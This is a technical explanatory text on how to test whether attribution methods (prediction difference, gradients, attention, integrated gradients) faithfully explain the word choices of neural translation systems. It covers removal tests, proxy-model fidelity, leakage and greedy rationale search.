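Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the right words should make the translated word much less probable. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those words should reduce its probability very little. Suppose *accessible* has a probability of 0.80 with the full German sentence, 0.20 without *verfügbar* and *machen*, and 0.70 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so this is a good highlight on both measures.

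Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also diverge. In the sentence about the mechanic, suppose the feminine noun has a probability of 0.90. Keeping only the highlighted words *mechanic* and *she* lowers it to 0.85, which gives a sufficiency of 0.05. Removing just *she* lowers it to 0.88, a drop of 0.02, because *her* is still in the sentence. Any removal test that measures only comprehensiveness would therefore undervalue the pronoun.

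When the highlight is a single word, comprehensiveness equals that word's prediction difference. If both remove words in the same way, no other method can beat prediction difference on a comprehensiveness test with k = 1, just as other methods could hardly beat erasure when one word was masked.

DeYoung and colleagues average both measures over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and report the scores of random highlights for comparison. Translation needs such a comparison too. In the earlier example, the probability of *to* falls only from 0.9 to 0.8 without the German sentence, so even an empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.1.

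On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, and LIME agreed much less, so the most plausible of these methods was not the most faithful by this measure. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim their measures are the best, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

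### Sentences unlike the training data

A sentence with five words missing is unlike the training data, so the translation may get worse only because the input is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests for this reason. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. They reply that, for a given trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the prediction to change. Asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

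Hase and colleagues offer another objection. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter then replaces each word with a special mask symbol. The classifier has never seen this symbol, so its response depends largely on its design and on the random numbers it started from. People expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data, but this one would partly reflect that design and those random numbers. Hase and colleagues propose to solve this by also training the model on sentences with words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

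The study by He and colleagues partly guards against both objections. It compares sets of the same size with the same kind of damage, so a general weakness on strange input should affect randomly chosen words too. The same ranking also appeared in two architectures and six translation directions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But removing a verb may still make a sentence stranger than removing a comma. Grammatical replacement avoids gaps, but the resulting nonsense isn't typical training data either.

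Sufficiency tests are more likely to give the system inputs unlike its training data, since they remove nearly every word. In their 2020 evaluation, Li and colleagues gave a German–English Transformer only the source word and the prefix word that each method ranked highest, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that the system was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Perplexity was 54.3 with the words from prediction difference, 193.4 with gradient norm, 196.9 with attention and 13,400 with gradient × input. The system had only 8,876 English units to choose from, so the last result is worse than guessing at random. Gradient × input may have picked bad words, but a system that does worse than chance is also clearly failing to handle its input. Li and colleagues blame the mismatch with training, and so trust these figures less.

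How unfamiliar the damaged text is also depends on the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted an input as unfamiliar if a language model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a general-purpose model, erasing the highlighted words made between 20% and 81% of inputs unfamiliar, depending on the attribution method, and replacing them with a mask symbol made over 90% unfamiliar. After the same model was trained on one task, at most 2.3% of the damaged inputs were unfamiliar. A translation system has a single task, like the task-trained model, but must generate text, like the general-purpose one, so neither set of results applies to it directly.

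To fix this, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh have a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text that pushes the first model towards a different answer. The better the highlights, the fewer words the second model should have to change. For the general-purpose model, the rankings of attribution methods agreed well across different editing models but poorly across different kinds of erasing and masking. In translation, the second model might replace *verfügbar* with *sichtbar* ("visible"), and a researcher would then check whether *accessible* disappears. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and leave translation for future work.

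### When the mask is also the baseline

The masking test may favour integrated gradients because both use zero embeddings. Integrated gradients use them as the baseline, so by completeness the scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the real sentence and an all-zero one. The masking test replaces the embeddings of some words with zeros and measures the effect.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that this can happen even in a model as simple as a weighted sum of inputs. They prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients and single-input removal are all optimal for this model if the test sets inputs to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if the test adds random noise. Suppose the output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so gradient × input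 correctly ranks b first. But the same small amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to a as when added to b, so the plain gradient correctly ranks a first.

They found the same instability in image classifiers, where the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the replacement value. Sarpong and Commey mention a more extreme case, in which the measure of faithfulness is whether the scores add up to the change in output. They point out that methods with completeness pass this test trivially.

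This does not matter very much for the 2019 study's main Chinese–English experiment, because integrated gradients also performed best with deletion and grammatical replacement, which involve no zero vectors. It matters more for the recurrent system and the other five translation directions, where the results rely on masking alone. The comparison with erasure is fairer, because erasure used the same mask to produce its ranking. The scores also differ somewhat from what the test measures. Integrated gradients explain the probabilities of the words in the original translation, whereas in the test the system translates the damaged sentence again, with a new prefix at every step.

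### Removal tests for generated text

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies a removal test to large language models, comparing text generated from only the highlighted sentences with text generated from everything else. Removing the highlighted sentences had a limited effect with every method, because the models could write plausible text from memory. Translation has a milder version of this problem with words like *to* after *accessible*, where removal may have little effect even if the highlight is right.

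Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more basic fault in a popular kind of removal test. These "soft" tests avoid a fixed cut-off by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept. But a method with generally higher scores keeps more words, which can improve its result. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better in this version).

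They fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers the expected share from 50% to about 36%. He and colleagues did not have this problem because they perturbed the same number of words for every method.

With the repair, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency result in both language models tested. But on comprehensiveness, random scores beat three of the eight attribution methods in one model and two in the other. Huang and Chan report that methods mostly beat random scores only when the expected share was above half. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The test still replaces embeddings with zeros, so the damaged inputs are unnatural.

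Integrated gradients did not stand out in either of these newer comparisons of attribution methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found them no better than random choice for the task-trained model on short film reviews, while gradient norm was clearly better. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the path from the baseline and Huang and Chan used 16, while the 2019 study used 300. With so few points the scores may be poor approximations, so these results are weak evidence about whether the 2019 ranking was right.

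## Predicting the model's choice from the highlighted words: the 2020 fidelity study

A translation system that receives only one or two words of a sentence may fail because the input is strange, even if the words are well chosen. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by training a new, smaller model that receives only the highlighted words. They then measured how well this proxy model predicts the word that the translation system chose. Suppose a method highlights *verfügbar* and *material* for *accessible*. If the proxy can predict *accessible* from those two words, the method scores well. The test needs no human annotation and covers every target word.

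### The lowest possible disagreement

Let f(c) be the word that the system ranks highest in context c, and let W(c) be the words that an attribution method highlights for f(c), with k from the source and k from the prefix. A proxy Q gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, using W(c) alone. The method's score is

min over Q of the average of −log Q(f(c) | W(c)),

where the average runs over all the contexts that the system might meet. Lower is better. The quantity −log Q is 0 if the proxy gives the system's choice a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

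With a single proxy, a bad score could mean either that the highlighted words are uninformative or that the proxy is badly designed. Taking the minimum over all possible proxies rules out the second explanation in principle. Earlier research on fidelity usually built a simple model to imitate a complicated one and judged the simple model. The 2020 study uses the proxy only to score the attribution method.

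The proxy has to predict the system's choice, even when that choice is wrong. If the system wrongly produces the feminine *governante*, a good highlight lets the proxy predict *governante*. This avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-made answers.

With k = 1, each example amounts to a small translation rule, such as *verfügbar* + *material* → *accessible*. Li and colleagues compare these rules to the word-level rules of older statistical systems, with the prefix word acting as a language model.

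### Three proxies and one procedure

Nobody can average over all possible sentences or search through all possible models. Li and colleagues therefore use a sample of sentences and three kinds of proxy:

- A feedforward network takes the highlighted words as an unordered collection and passes them through three fully connected layers.
- A recurrent network reads the highlighted words in both directions and mixes the resulting vectors with attention weights.
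- A self-attention network does the same with Transformer layers in place of the recurrent ones.

For each attribution method, the procedure is:

1. Run the translation system over the training and test sentences, with the human translation as the prefix, and record its top choice at every step.
2. Compute the attribution scores for that choice and keep the top k source words and the top k prefix words.
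3. Train each proxy on the training sentences to predict the recorded choices from the highlighted words.
4. Apply the trained proxies to the test sentences and average −log Q over all target words.
5. Convert each average to perplexity and report the lowest of the three.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average from step 4, which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A perplexity of 5.5 means the proxy typically gives the system's choice a probability of 1/5.5, or 0.18, and a perplexity of 119.5 means a typical probability of 0.008. A few very bad predictions can raise perplexity a lot. For example, if the proxy gives one choice a probability of 0.5 and another 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.26, but the geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10.

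### Results for German–English

The main experiment used a two-layer Transformer trained on the 167,000 sentence pairs of the German–English IWSLT data. With k = 1, every proxy received one source word and one prefix word. The table gives the perplexities. For comparison, the last row has the earlier figures for the original system with all other words masked:

| Proxy | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient × input |
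|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 5.8 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 131.2 |
| Recurrent | 5.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 126.7 |
| Self-attention | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| Original system | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |

Given the two words chosen by prediction difference, the self-attention proxy assigns the system's choice a typical probability about twice as high as with gradient norm and over 20 times as high as with gradient × input. Li and colleagues conclude that prediction difference, gradient norm and attention are all good explanation methods, with prediction difference the best. They found the same order for a recurrent translation system, where the self-attention proxy scored 6.5 with prediction difference, 8.1 with gradient norm and 154.9 with gradient × input (lower is better). They left attention out of this comparison because the recurrent system has no attention over the prefix.

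The three trained proxies differ greatly in design but give nearly the same figures. This suggests that the results do not depend much on the choice of proxy, although a better one might still exist. Attention's third place is less certain because Li and colleagues write their attention formula for one layer with one head. The Transformer had two layers with four heads each, and alignment studies have found large differences between layers.

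The 2020 study did not include random highlights for comparison. A proxy given no highlighted words could still learn that *the* and *to* are common, so some of a proxy's success does not depend on the highlights. Without a random baseline, readers also cannot tell whether gradient × input merely chooses less useful words than the other methods or does no better than chance.

### Why the proxy needs its own training

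Training a proxy lowered perplexity by a factor of about 10 for prediction difference and over 100 for gradient × input. Much of the original system's high perplexity therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than a lack of information in the highlighted words.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already argued for retraining when testing interpretability methods on images. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they replace the pixels a method ranks highest with the average colour, in both training and test images, and then train a new classifier on the altered images. If its accuracy falls sharply, the method had found informative pixels.

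They showed the need for retraining by replacing 90% of pixels at random. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Without retraining, the drop would have suggested that almost all the useful information was gone.

They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell fairly quickly when they removed features without retraining, so this worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

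In ROAR's tests on three image collections, two popular methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identified a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps, so ROAR's rankings call for some caution.

The translation test keeps the highlighted words instead of removing them. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping pixels, but the accuracies were so close that the test barely distinguished the methods. Keeping words distinguishes the methods better in translation, probably because a random tenth of an image still contains most of what a classifier needs, while one word of a German sentence usually leaves out most of the meaning.

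ROAR also trains its classifier on the correct labels, whereas Li and colleagues train their proxies on the system's own choices, which makes their test more specific to the system under study. In both tests, however, the retrained model is not the model that the highlights are supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation because inputs whose removal hurts a retrained model were very likely also informative to the original one. This argument is weaker for a test that keeps words, since a good score shows only that the words are enough for some model.

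### How far the ranking holds

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more IWSLT datasets and on three much larger WMT datasets. The WMT data contain between 4.5 million and 40.8 million sentence pairs, too many for the slower attribution methods, so they extracted highlights from a sample of 1 million pairs. For Chinese–English, doubling the sample to 2 million changed little. The table gives perplexity for the Transformers with the self-attention proxy:

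| Dataset | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT German–English | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| IWSLT Chinese–English | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| IWSLT French–English | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| WMT German–English | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| WMT Chinese–English | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| WMT French–English | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

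The methods rank in the same order in every row. When the original system served as the proxy, however, attention moved ahead of gradient norm on WMT German–English and Chinese–English, so the conclusion can depend on whether the proxy is trained.

The order also stayed the same for larger values of k. Perplexity fell as k increased, as expected with more words for the proxy to use. For every method except gradient × input, the improvement was smaller beyond k = 2. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a few words are enough to explain a prediction.

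The 2020 study tested stability on a thousand random test sets of various sizes, drawn from the IWSLT Chinese–English test data. Even with samples of 1% of the data, the trained proxies reproduced the original ranking in at least 97.1% of cases. The untrained system reproduced it in 53.0% of cases with samples that small, and in only 75.4% with samples as large as the full test set. This is a good argument for trained proxies, but a test with a consistent bias would also give a stable ranking.

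The proxies also had to cope with conditions that they had not met in training:

| Test condition | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefix, system's choice (as in training) | 5.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 119.5 |
| System's own prefix and choice | 4.7 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 115.0 |
| Human prefix and human word | 23.3 | 42.0 | 57.1 | 223.4 |

The proxies did better on the system's own translations than under the conditions they were trained in. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the system tends to choose common words when it translates freely, and common words are easier to predict. Perplexity was much higher for words from human translations, which the proxies had not learned to predict.

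Li and colleagues conjecture that prediction difference does so well because it finds patterns that recur across sentences. In the IWSLT German–English data, it produced 1.62 million different rules, compared with 1.89 million for gradient norm, 1.97 million for attention and 2.62 million for gradient × input. About 77% of the rules from prediction difference occurred only once, compared with 90% for gradient × input. Fewer rules with more examples of each are easier for a proxy to learn. A smaller set of rules may reflect regularities in the translation system, but a method could also produce one by making its highlights more uniform than the system's behaviour.

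### Target words without a link

A proxy can also test explanations of words that the alignment error rate (AER) leaves out. Li and colleagues give a Chinese sentence that describes parked planes and delayed flights, with only a comma between the two parts. The English translation is "The airfields were crowded with airplanes as a result of many flight delays." No Chinese word corresponds to *as a result of*, so annotators link these four words to nothing in the source, and AER skips them. The system still had some basis for producing each word. For *as*, it may have been the relation between the two parts of the sentence, and for *of*, the preceding English words.

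Unaligned target words made up 7.8% of target words in the IWSLT Chinese–English test set, 4.7% in a second Chinese–English set and 9.2% in the German–English set that Ding and colleagues had also used. Li and colleagues include these words in their perplexities but don't report results for them separately. Since more than nine out of ten target words are aligned, a method could explain the unaligned ones badly and still get a good overall score.

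AER and the proxy test ranked the methods in mostly the same order. Prediction difference came first and gradient × input last by both measures on all three test sets. The only reversal was on WMT Chinese–English, where attention had a lower AER than gradient norm (42.1 against 49.3) but a higher perplexity (27.3 against 16.5). Li and colleagues describe the AER ranking as highly dependent on the task, which slightly overstates one reversal. The agreement is reassuring for anyone who wants explanations to be both plausible and faithful, but it could also mean that both tests favor methods that highlight the source words that translate the target word.

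### Would smoothing have helped gradient × input?

Li and colleagues take gradient × input from Ding and colleagues, but they define it as the product of the gradient and the embedding and don't mention SmoothGrad. Their alignment scores also look like those of the unsmoothed method. AER was 73.5 for German–English and 79.2 on both Chinese–English test sets. In 2019, on the same German–English test set, the Transformer had scored 77.7 without smoothing and 36.4 with it. The version of gradient × input that came last was therefore almost certainly unsmoothed, so its rank is not good evidence against the smoothed version that Ding and colleagues recommend for Transformers.

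The smoothed version might have come much closer to prediction difference, which had an AER of 34.1 on that test set. But better alignment doesn't guarantee a better result from a proxy. In the image experiments of Hooker and colleagues, ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient, while a variant that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random choice. Squaring discards the sign, so the variant is closer to a smoothed gradient norm than to smoothed gradient × input.

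The proxy-test result on a recurrent system is another reason for caution, because a lack of smoothing doesn't obviously explain it. Gradient × input scored 154.9 in that test, against 8.1 for gradient norm. In 2019, unsmoothed gradient × input had an AER of 47.5 on a recurrent system, not far behind the 41.0 for gradient norm. However, the two studies used different systems, and AER does not check the prefix word, which gradient × input may choose especially badly. Running the proxy test with smoothed gradients would settle whether smoothing matters here.

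### Predictable does not mean used

A proxy gives a high score to words that predict the system's choice, even if the system did not use them. Suppose a system translating "The mechanic said she had lost her keys" into Spanish relies entirely on *her* to choose the feminine noun for "mechanic". A method that highlights *she* is wrong, but it would still get a perfect score, because *she* and *her* usually occur together and the proxy can predict the feminine noun equally well from either.

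An even simpler method could ignore the inside of the network, look up the system's choice in a dictionary, and highlight the matching German word. It would highlight *verfügbar* for *accessible* and *wir* for *we*, and the proxy would probably learn these pairs easily. The method would produce few distinct rules and low perplexity without revealing anything about how the system arrived at its choice.

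The test can also penalize an accurate highlight. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that attention often concentrates on the final full stop when the system is using little of the source. A full stop does little to help a proxy predict the system's choice, so attention scores badly in those cases even though it correctly shows where the weight went.

The underlying assumption is close to one that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. A proxy predicts from two words, while the translation system has the whole sentence and prefix. Agreement between them shows only that those two words contain enough information to predict the system's choice.

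### When the selection gives away the answer

A highlighting method is given the output word before it selects source words, so its selection can reveal that word. Suppose the system translates *verfügbar* as *accessible* half the time and *available* the other half, depending on the rest of the sentence. If a method always highlights *verfügbar*, the proxy can only give each translation a probability of 0.5, so perplexity is 2. Now suppose the method highlights *verfügbar* when the system chose *accessible*, but a comma when it chose *available*. The proxy learns this code in training and predicts every choice with certainty, so perplexity falls to 1, even though the comma doesn't explain why the system chose *available*.

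This is called leakage, and it has occurred in practice. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined explanation methods that train one network to select inputs and another to predict the label from the selection. On images of handwritten digits, one such pair reached 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image. The selecting network had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

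Li and colleagues didn't train their attribution methods to help the proxy, so a deliberate code of this kind is unlikely. But ordinary attribution methods can also leak information through the positions they highlight. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on only the positions of highlighted pixels, not their colours. With smoothed integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy on a standard set of small images, compared with 85% for a classifier given the complete images. In a simpler example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Any sensible method highlights the object, so the location of the highlight gives the answer even if the highlighted pixels are blanked out.

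Leakage through position probably matters less in the translation test. With k = 1, the feedforward proxy received one source word and one prefix word as an unordered collection, yet its perplexity for prediction difference was 5.8, close to the self-attention proxy's 5.5. The proxy can still learn a good deal from which word the method picked.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, provide an exact test for this. A selection does not leak the label y if

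P(y | selected words) = P(y | selected words, and the method selected them).

In other words, knowing that the method picked these words should add nothing to what the words themselves contain. Their example has two independent inputs, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

| a | b | What the method selects | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | b = 1 | 1 |
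| 1 | 0 | b = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Someone who knows only that a is 1 should consider the labels 1 and 2 equally likely. But this method selects a only when both inputs are 1, so anyone who knows how it selects inputs can be certain that the label is 2. A predictor can be right every time, even though the method never shows it more than one input.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method can avoid leaking any information about the label or the hidden inputs only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected inputs. None of the attribution methods in the translation study can satisfy this condition, because they use the whole context to rank the words.

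### Which word comes next

In translation, this kind of leakage occurs even when the highlights are sensible. Suppose the English translation is "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone", which has ten words. If a proxy's input shows only that the German sentence contains *verfügbar*, the word being predicted could be any of the ten. Adding that a method highlighted *verfügbar* for this prediction makes *accessible* much more likely.

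Without such a hint, the translation system had to infer from the prefix that it had already translated *machen* and *material* and that *verfügbar* came next. The proxy is given the result of this inference, and its success is then attributed to the highlighted words.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues describe a similar fault in methods that select inputs. In their example, one input determines which of two groups of other inputs matters. The selecting network learns to show the correct group but never the input that decided between them, because the predictor can infer which case applies from the group shown. In translation, the prefix words that mark the system's position in the sentence act much like that deciding input. A method could leave out most of them and still score well when tested with a proxy.

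A reader benefits from learning that *verfügbar* is the word now being translated, but a low perplexity does not show that the system needed only *verfügbar* and one prefix word.

It is unclear how much this affects the ranking. Attention may be at a disadvantage because it gives every candidate the same weights, which makes it harder to tell whether the system chose *accessible* or *available*. However, gradient × input starts from the chosen word and still comes last, so starting from the chosen word is not enough for a good score.

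### Evidence that never reaches the proxy

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that highlights for a chosen answer can also hide the evidence against it. They imagine a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out *denies*, the chance may appear to be 80%. In translation, signed methods also hide words like *nur*, which counted against *should*, because they rank such words last and the proxy never receives them.

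The proxy may then be far more confident than the system was, and the test rewards this because it counts only the system's first choice. Suppose the system gave *accessible* a probability of 0.4 and *available* 0.35. A proxy that gives *accessible* 0.99 gets an almost perfect score. Li and colleagues note that one could compare the complete probability distributions instead, but they avoided this because it needs more memory. Comparing distributions would be better for a developer who wants to know why the system gave the two words similar probabilities.

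### Training the proxy on random words

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prevent a proxy from learning a code by training it on randomly selected inputs and using the attribution method's selections only for testing. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, keeps each input with probability one half during training. In the earlier example, it would learn what *verfügbar* or a comma generally implies about the next word, but not that a particular method uses commas to mark *available*. Researchers can also use the same proxy to evaluate every attribution method, whereas Li and colleagues had to train new ones for each.

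For translation, the random selection would need some adjustment. When the system predicts *accessible*, there are nine source words and seven prefix words. If each were kept with probability one half, exactly one source word and one prefix word would remain only about once in a thousand times, so the proxy would almost never train on highlights like those for k = 1. Varying the share of words kept could help. Even then, a proxy trained this way would no longer learn from the highlight which word comes next, so all methods would probably look worse at k = 1, and a fair comparison might need more prefix words.

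Rong and colleagues instead replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that a classifier can't easily tell which pixels are missing. With a fixed replacement colour, removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first gave unrelated rankings of the attribution methods (a correlation of −0.01). With the noisy averages, the correlation rose to 0.61. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the technique depends on the properties of images. The average of *alle* and *machen* is not a plausible substitute for *verfügbar*, so random training selections look like the more practical safeguard for translation.

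## Finding the smallest sufficient set of words: the 2021 rationale study

Instead of training a proxy, one can train the translation system itself on incomplete sentences and then find out how few words it needs to make the same choice. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, did this for both language models and translation systems. They call the explanation of a predicted word its rationale. If C is the set of all source and prefix words and y is the word that the model ranks highest given C, the rationale is

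the smallest S ⊆ C for which y is also the word that the model ranks highest given S.

This definition needs no cut-off k, so a rationale may have one word for one prediction and six for the next. Source and prefix words are also chosen from a single pool, whereas Li and colleagues always took k of each. When the model predicts *to* after "accessible", the rationale might be *accessible* alone, which would show that the prefix is enough to predict *to*.

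### Building the set one word at a time

When the system predicts *accessible*, the context contains nine German words and seven English ones. These 16 words have 65,536 possible subsets. A context of 40 words has about 1.1 trillion, and each target word needs its own search, so checking every subset is not feasible.

Vafa and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It starts with no words, tries adding each available word in turn, and keeps the one that gives y the highest probability. It repeats this until y ranks first. With invented probabilities, the search for *accessible* might go as follows:

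| Word added | Probability of *accessible* | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | *the*, 0.06 |
| *verfügbar* | 0.30 | *available*, 0.45 |
| *material* (English) | 0.36 | *available*, 0.40 |
| *make* | 0.48 | *available*, 0.33 |

The rationale is *verfügbar*, *material* and *make*. Finding it took 16 + 15 + 14 = 45 trials, and a search that had to add all 16 words would take only 136.

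The search stops as soon as *accessible* ranks first, even if the full context would have given it a probability of 0.9. A stricter rule would also require confidence. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) applies such a rule to language models. It uses only correct and confident predictions, and looks for the shortest run of words immediately before each one that keeps it correct and confident. A 40-word context has only 40 such runs, so this search is much easier, but it would suit only the prefix of a translation, because the source words that matter can be anywhere in the sentence.

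Greedy search can also miss the smallest set. Suppose *y* needs a probability above 0.4 to rank first. Word *a* alone gives it 0.3, and *b* or *c* alone gives it 0.1. Adding *b* or *c* to *a* raises it only to 0.35, but *b* and *c* together give 0.7, with or without *a*. The search picks *a* first and must then add both other words before *y* ranks first, so it returns three words even though *b* and *c* would be enough.

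Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search in the opposite direction to explain classifiers. They start with the full input and repeatedly mask the word whose loss weakens the original decision least, until none are left. Then they put the words back, last removed first, until the classifier makes that decision again. In the example, a would go first and the result would be b and c. They argue that this handles interactions better because it always tests a word together with the others that remain. It also guarantees that no single word in the result is unnecessary.

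However, the backward search must run to the end. For one handwritten 9, the classifier's confidence fell below the threshold and later recovered as more pixels were removed, so stopping at the first fall would have left a larger set than necessary. A complete backward search over 16 words takes 136 trials, three times as many as the forward search for *accessible*.

### Training on incomplete contexts

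Both searches have to run the model on fragments of a sentence. Li and colleagues' German–English Transformer sometimes did worse than chance on such fragments, so a greedy search on that system would have based its first choices on unreliable probabilities.

Vafa and colleagues require the model's predictions from different fragments to be compatible, which means that a single joint distribution could have produced them all. For a context of two words a and b, this implies

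P(y | a) = Σ_b P(b | a) × P(y | a, b).

When b is missing, the model should average over the words that could fill the gap. For example, suppose the gap in "The mechanic said ___ had lost the keys" is *she* 30% of the time and *he* 70%. If the Spanish word for "mechanic" is feminine with probability 0.9 when the pronoun is *she* and 0.05 when it is *he*, then it should be feminine with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305 when the pronoun is missing. A model that wasn't trained on sentences with gaps could give almost any probability.

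Brief extra training, or fine-tuning, on contexts with missing words can bring the model close to this. If the words are missing at random, the training also guards against leakage, as Jethani and colleagues' evaluator does.

Carter and colleagues did not change the classifier and replaced each missing word with the average embedding of the vocabulary. They found that zero embeddings and deletion changed the predictions more, which they considered undesirable. Li and colleagues saw almost no difference between a zero embedding and an average over random words, but they measured only whether the top word matched an alignment.

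### Shorter sets than a ranking gives

One can compare an attribution method with a direct search by adding words in the order of their attribution scores until the model makes its original choice. The better method needs fewer words. In tests on language modelling and translation, Vafa and colleagues found that greedy search did best by this measure among the methods they compared.

Greedy search has a built-in advantage because it tests at every step what the comparison measures. A ranking also includes words that repeat the same evidence. If *she* and *her* have the two highest scores, both go into the set, although one may be enough. Greedy search would add *her* only if it still helped after adding *she*.

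Carter and colleagues report results for a recurrent network that rates a beer's aroma from a written review. The sufficient sets found by their method had a median length of 3.9% of the text, compared with 5.1% for masking one word at a time, 7.2% for LIME and 7.7% for integrated gradients. The longest set took up 17.3% of a review with their method and 89.7% with integrated gradients. These are classification results, but the advantage over masking one word at a time is what one would expect if words overlap in meaning.

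A large sufficient set can mean that a prediction draws on many words, or that the method ranked a few important ones badly. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) examined how many words language models must keep to preserve their performance. The number grew with the length of the context, though more slowly than the context itself. Attention ranks the useful words imperfectly, so a longer context may require keeping more words even if the number of useful ones hasn't changed.

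Vafa and colleagues also collected a dataset in which people marked rationales for individual predictions, and greedy rationales were the most similar to the human ones. Short sets are likely to do well in such comparisons, because if a method selects ten words and a person marked two, at least eight of the ten will not match.

The words a person chooses may not be sufficient for the model either. For one beer review, Carter and colleagues' network predicted an aroma score of 0.93 from the whole text but only about 0.62 from the sentences a person had marked as describing the aroma. The network was evidently using other parts of the review, which an explanation that matched the human marks would have missed.

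### Adding words that should not matter

Vafa and colleagues use another test that doesn't require a person to choose the right words. They attach an unrelated passage, called a distractor, to the input and count how often the rationale includes words from the distractor. In translation, one could add *Der Zug kommt um acht Uhr an* ("The train arrives at eight") to the sentence about accessible material. If the rationale for *accessible* includes *Zug*, the rationale is almost certainly wrong.

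A word alignment can't provide this kind of evidence, because a pronoun that isn't linked to a noun may still have determined the noun's gender. There is no comparable reason for *Zug* to influence *accessible*.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, had used a similar idea for classifiers. They shuffled the sentences of their test documents, joined them ten at a time, and classified the resulting hybrid documents. An explanation method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a document of the predicted class. For example, if the classifier assigned a hybrid to Middle East politics, the top word had to come from a post in that newsgroup. They discarded the 14% to 20% of newsgroup hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the sentences.

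The table gives the share of hits on newsgroup posts for two recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM) and a convolutional network. The gradient norm is Euclidean.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Blanking one word | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
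| LIMSSE | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

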